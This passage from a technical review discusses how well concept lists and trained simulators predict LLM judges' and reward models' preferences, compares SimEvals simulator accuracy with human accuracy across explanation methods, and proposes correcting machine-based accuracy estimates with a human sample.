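On new pairs, the regression predicted the judges' choices 78% to 85% of the time, the two reward models' about 70% and people's 65.5%. No person made these predictions, so the figures measure how much information the concepts contain, not how much a reader would learn from them. The regression was most accurate for Gemini 1.5 Pro when that model was asked to reason step by step (85.0%). Some of that accuracy may come from using the same model to mark the concepts and make the choices. This cannot explain all of it, because the regression agreed with the systems it explained more closely than any two of them agreed with each other.

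These concepts also come from reading the responses rather than from the vectors inside the judge, so they could describe features that merely accompany whatever the judge responds to. Calderon and colleagues tested this by asking another language model to write new responses guided by a judge's four most important concepts. Counting ties as half, Gemini 1.5 Pro preferred these to ordinary responses 85.9% of the time, compared with 65.1% when the four concepts were random. For one reward model, the figures were 55.1% and 44.1%. This works like a counterfactual test and is better evidence than prediction alone that the concepts affect the judge's preferences.

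One could do the same for SimLM by fitting a regression to its choices, with the activation products of the shared concepts as inputs. One could then edit passages to strengthen the concepts with the largest weights and check whether those passages rise in the ranking.

### Simulators trained from scratch

A small model trained only for the test lacks the outside knowledge that a language model has. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (Chen, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) proposes using such small models to choose explanations before a human study. Its method, SimEvals, trains a separate model for each kind of explanation to predict the correct answer from what a participant would see.

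The table compares the simulator's accuracy after 16 training examples with that of people. The first task was to predict an income classifier's output, and the human figures come from Hase and Bansal. The second was to predict whether increasing one attribute would increase a model's output, and Chen and colleagues tested 20 crowd workers per condition.

| Task | Explanation | Trained model | People |
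|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the output | None | 82.3% | 70.7% |
| | Anchor | 89.2% | 75.8% |
| | LIME | 94.2% | 81.9% |
| Predict the effect of a change | None | 55.6% | 48.6% |
| | GAM | 53.5% | 45.7% |
| | SHAP | 52.5% | 41.4% |
| | LIME | 94.5% | 69.4% |

LIME was the best explanation for both the trained models and people, but its gain in the second task was 39 points for the trained model and 21 for people. Many crowd workers learned to use LIME, but some never did. In a third task, detecting faulty training data, SHAP and GAM were instead well ahead of LIME for both. The trained model reached 100% with either explanation, while people reached only 67.4% with SHAP and 64.4% with GAM. Chen and colleagues conclude that large gaps between explanations carry over to people, while small gaps and the accuracies themselves may not.

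The first task is weaker support than it looks, because the trained model received an explanation for every test item, whereas Hase and Bansal's students had none for the new inputs in their forward task. The other two comparisons gave both sides the same information.

For concept lists, a simulator trained only on concept numbers and activations would measure how well people could predict preferences by comparing numbers. Unlike a fixed rule such as adding up the products, it could learn the best way to combine the entries. It could not show whether the descriptions matter, because its input would not include them.

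### When a machine's score can stand for a person's

Hong and Roth gave two language models the same kind of task as their human volunteers. Explanations raised the stronger model's accuracy by about 15 points and the weaker one's by about 31, but people's by only 2. Anyone who had run only the automated test would have greatly overestimated the benefit to people.

Some of that difference probably comes from the scoring. Without explanations, the weaker model answered only 40.5% of one set of yes-or-no questions correctly, which is below chance. The study reports how often the models guessed, so they could apparently decline to answer, and explanations may have led them to answer more often. People had to answer every question. The language models' averages also cover explanations from three models, while people saw only GPT-4's.

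Language models and people may also respond to different qualities in an explanation. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, rewriting the evidence in more fluent prose helped a language model only very slightly. GPT-4's fluent explanations mainly raised people's confidence.

Statistical tests can assess whether a language model can replace human annotators. Calderon and colleagues used one to compare Gemini's marks with those of six annotators. Gemini was at least as close to the majority as a human annotator 85% of the time. This supports using Gemini to judge which response is clearer, but it would not be enough to justify using it in a prediction experiment. Such an experiment measures how often people are right, and a simulator that is right more often than they are would overestimate this.

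For a pairwise task, the simulator should also receive each pair in both orders. The judges that Calderon and colleagues examined changed their choice in roughly 10% to 30% of cases when the order of the two responses was reversed, depending on the model and the prompt.

The safest way to use a machine's score is to correct it with a human sample. Let $m_j$ be 1 if the machine predicts pair $j$ correctly and 0 if not, and let $h_j$ be the same for a person. With machine predictions for $N$ pairs and human predictions for a random $n$ of them, an estimate of human accuracy is

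$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}m_j+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(h_j-m_j)$$

The second term removes the machine's average advantage or disadvantage. When $N$ is large, nearly all the uncertainty comes from this term, so the machine reduces the number of human judgments needed only if it tends to be right and wrong on the same pairs as people. Suppose both are right 90% of the time. If they are right or wrong together on 97% of pairs, the correction needs a third as many human judgments as a purely human study of the same precision. At 91%, it needs just as many. If their errors are independent, they match on only 82% of pairs, and the correction needs twice as many.

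Park and colleagues' students got about 47 of the 600 pairs wrong. A language model given the same passages and lists could replace them if it missed mostly the same 47. Estimating what the lists add would also require answers from people without the lists, which nobody has collected, because a model that matches people who have the lists may not match people who don't.
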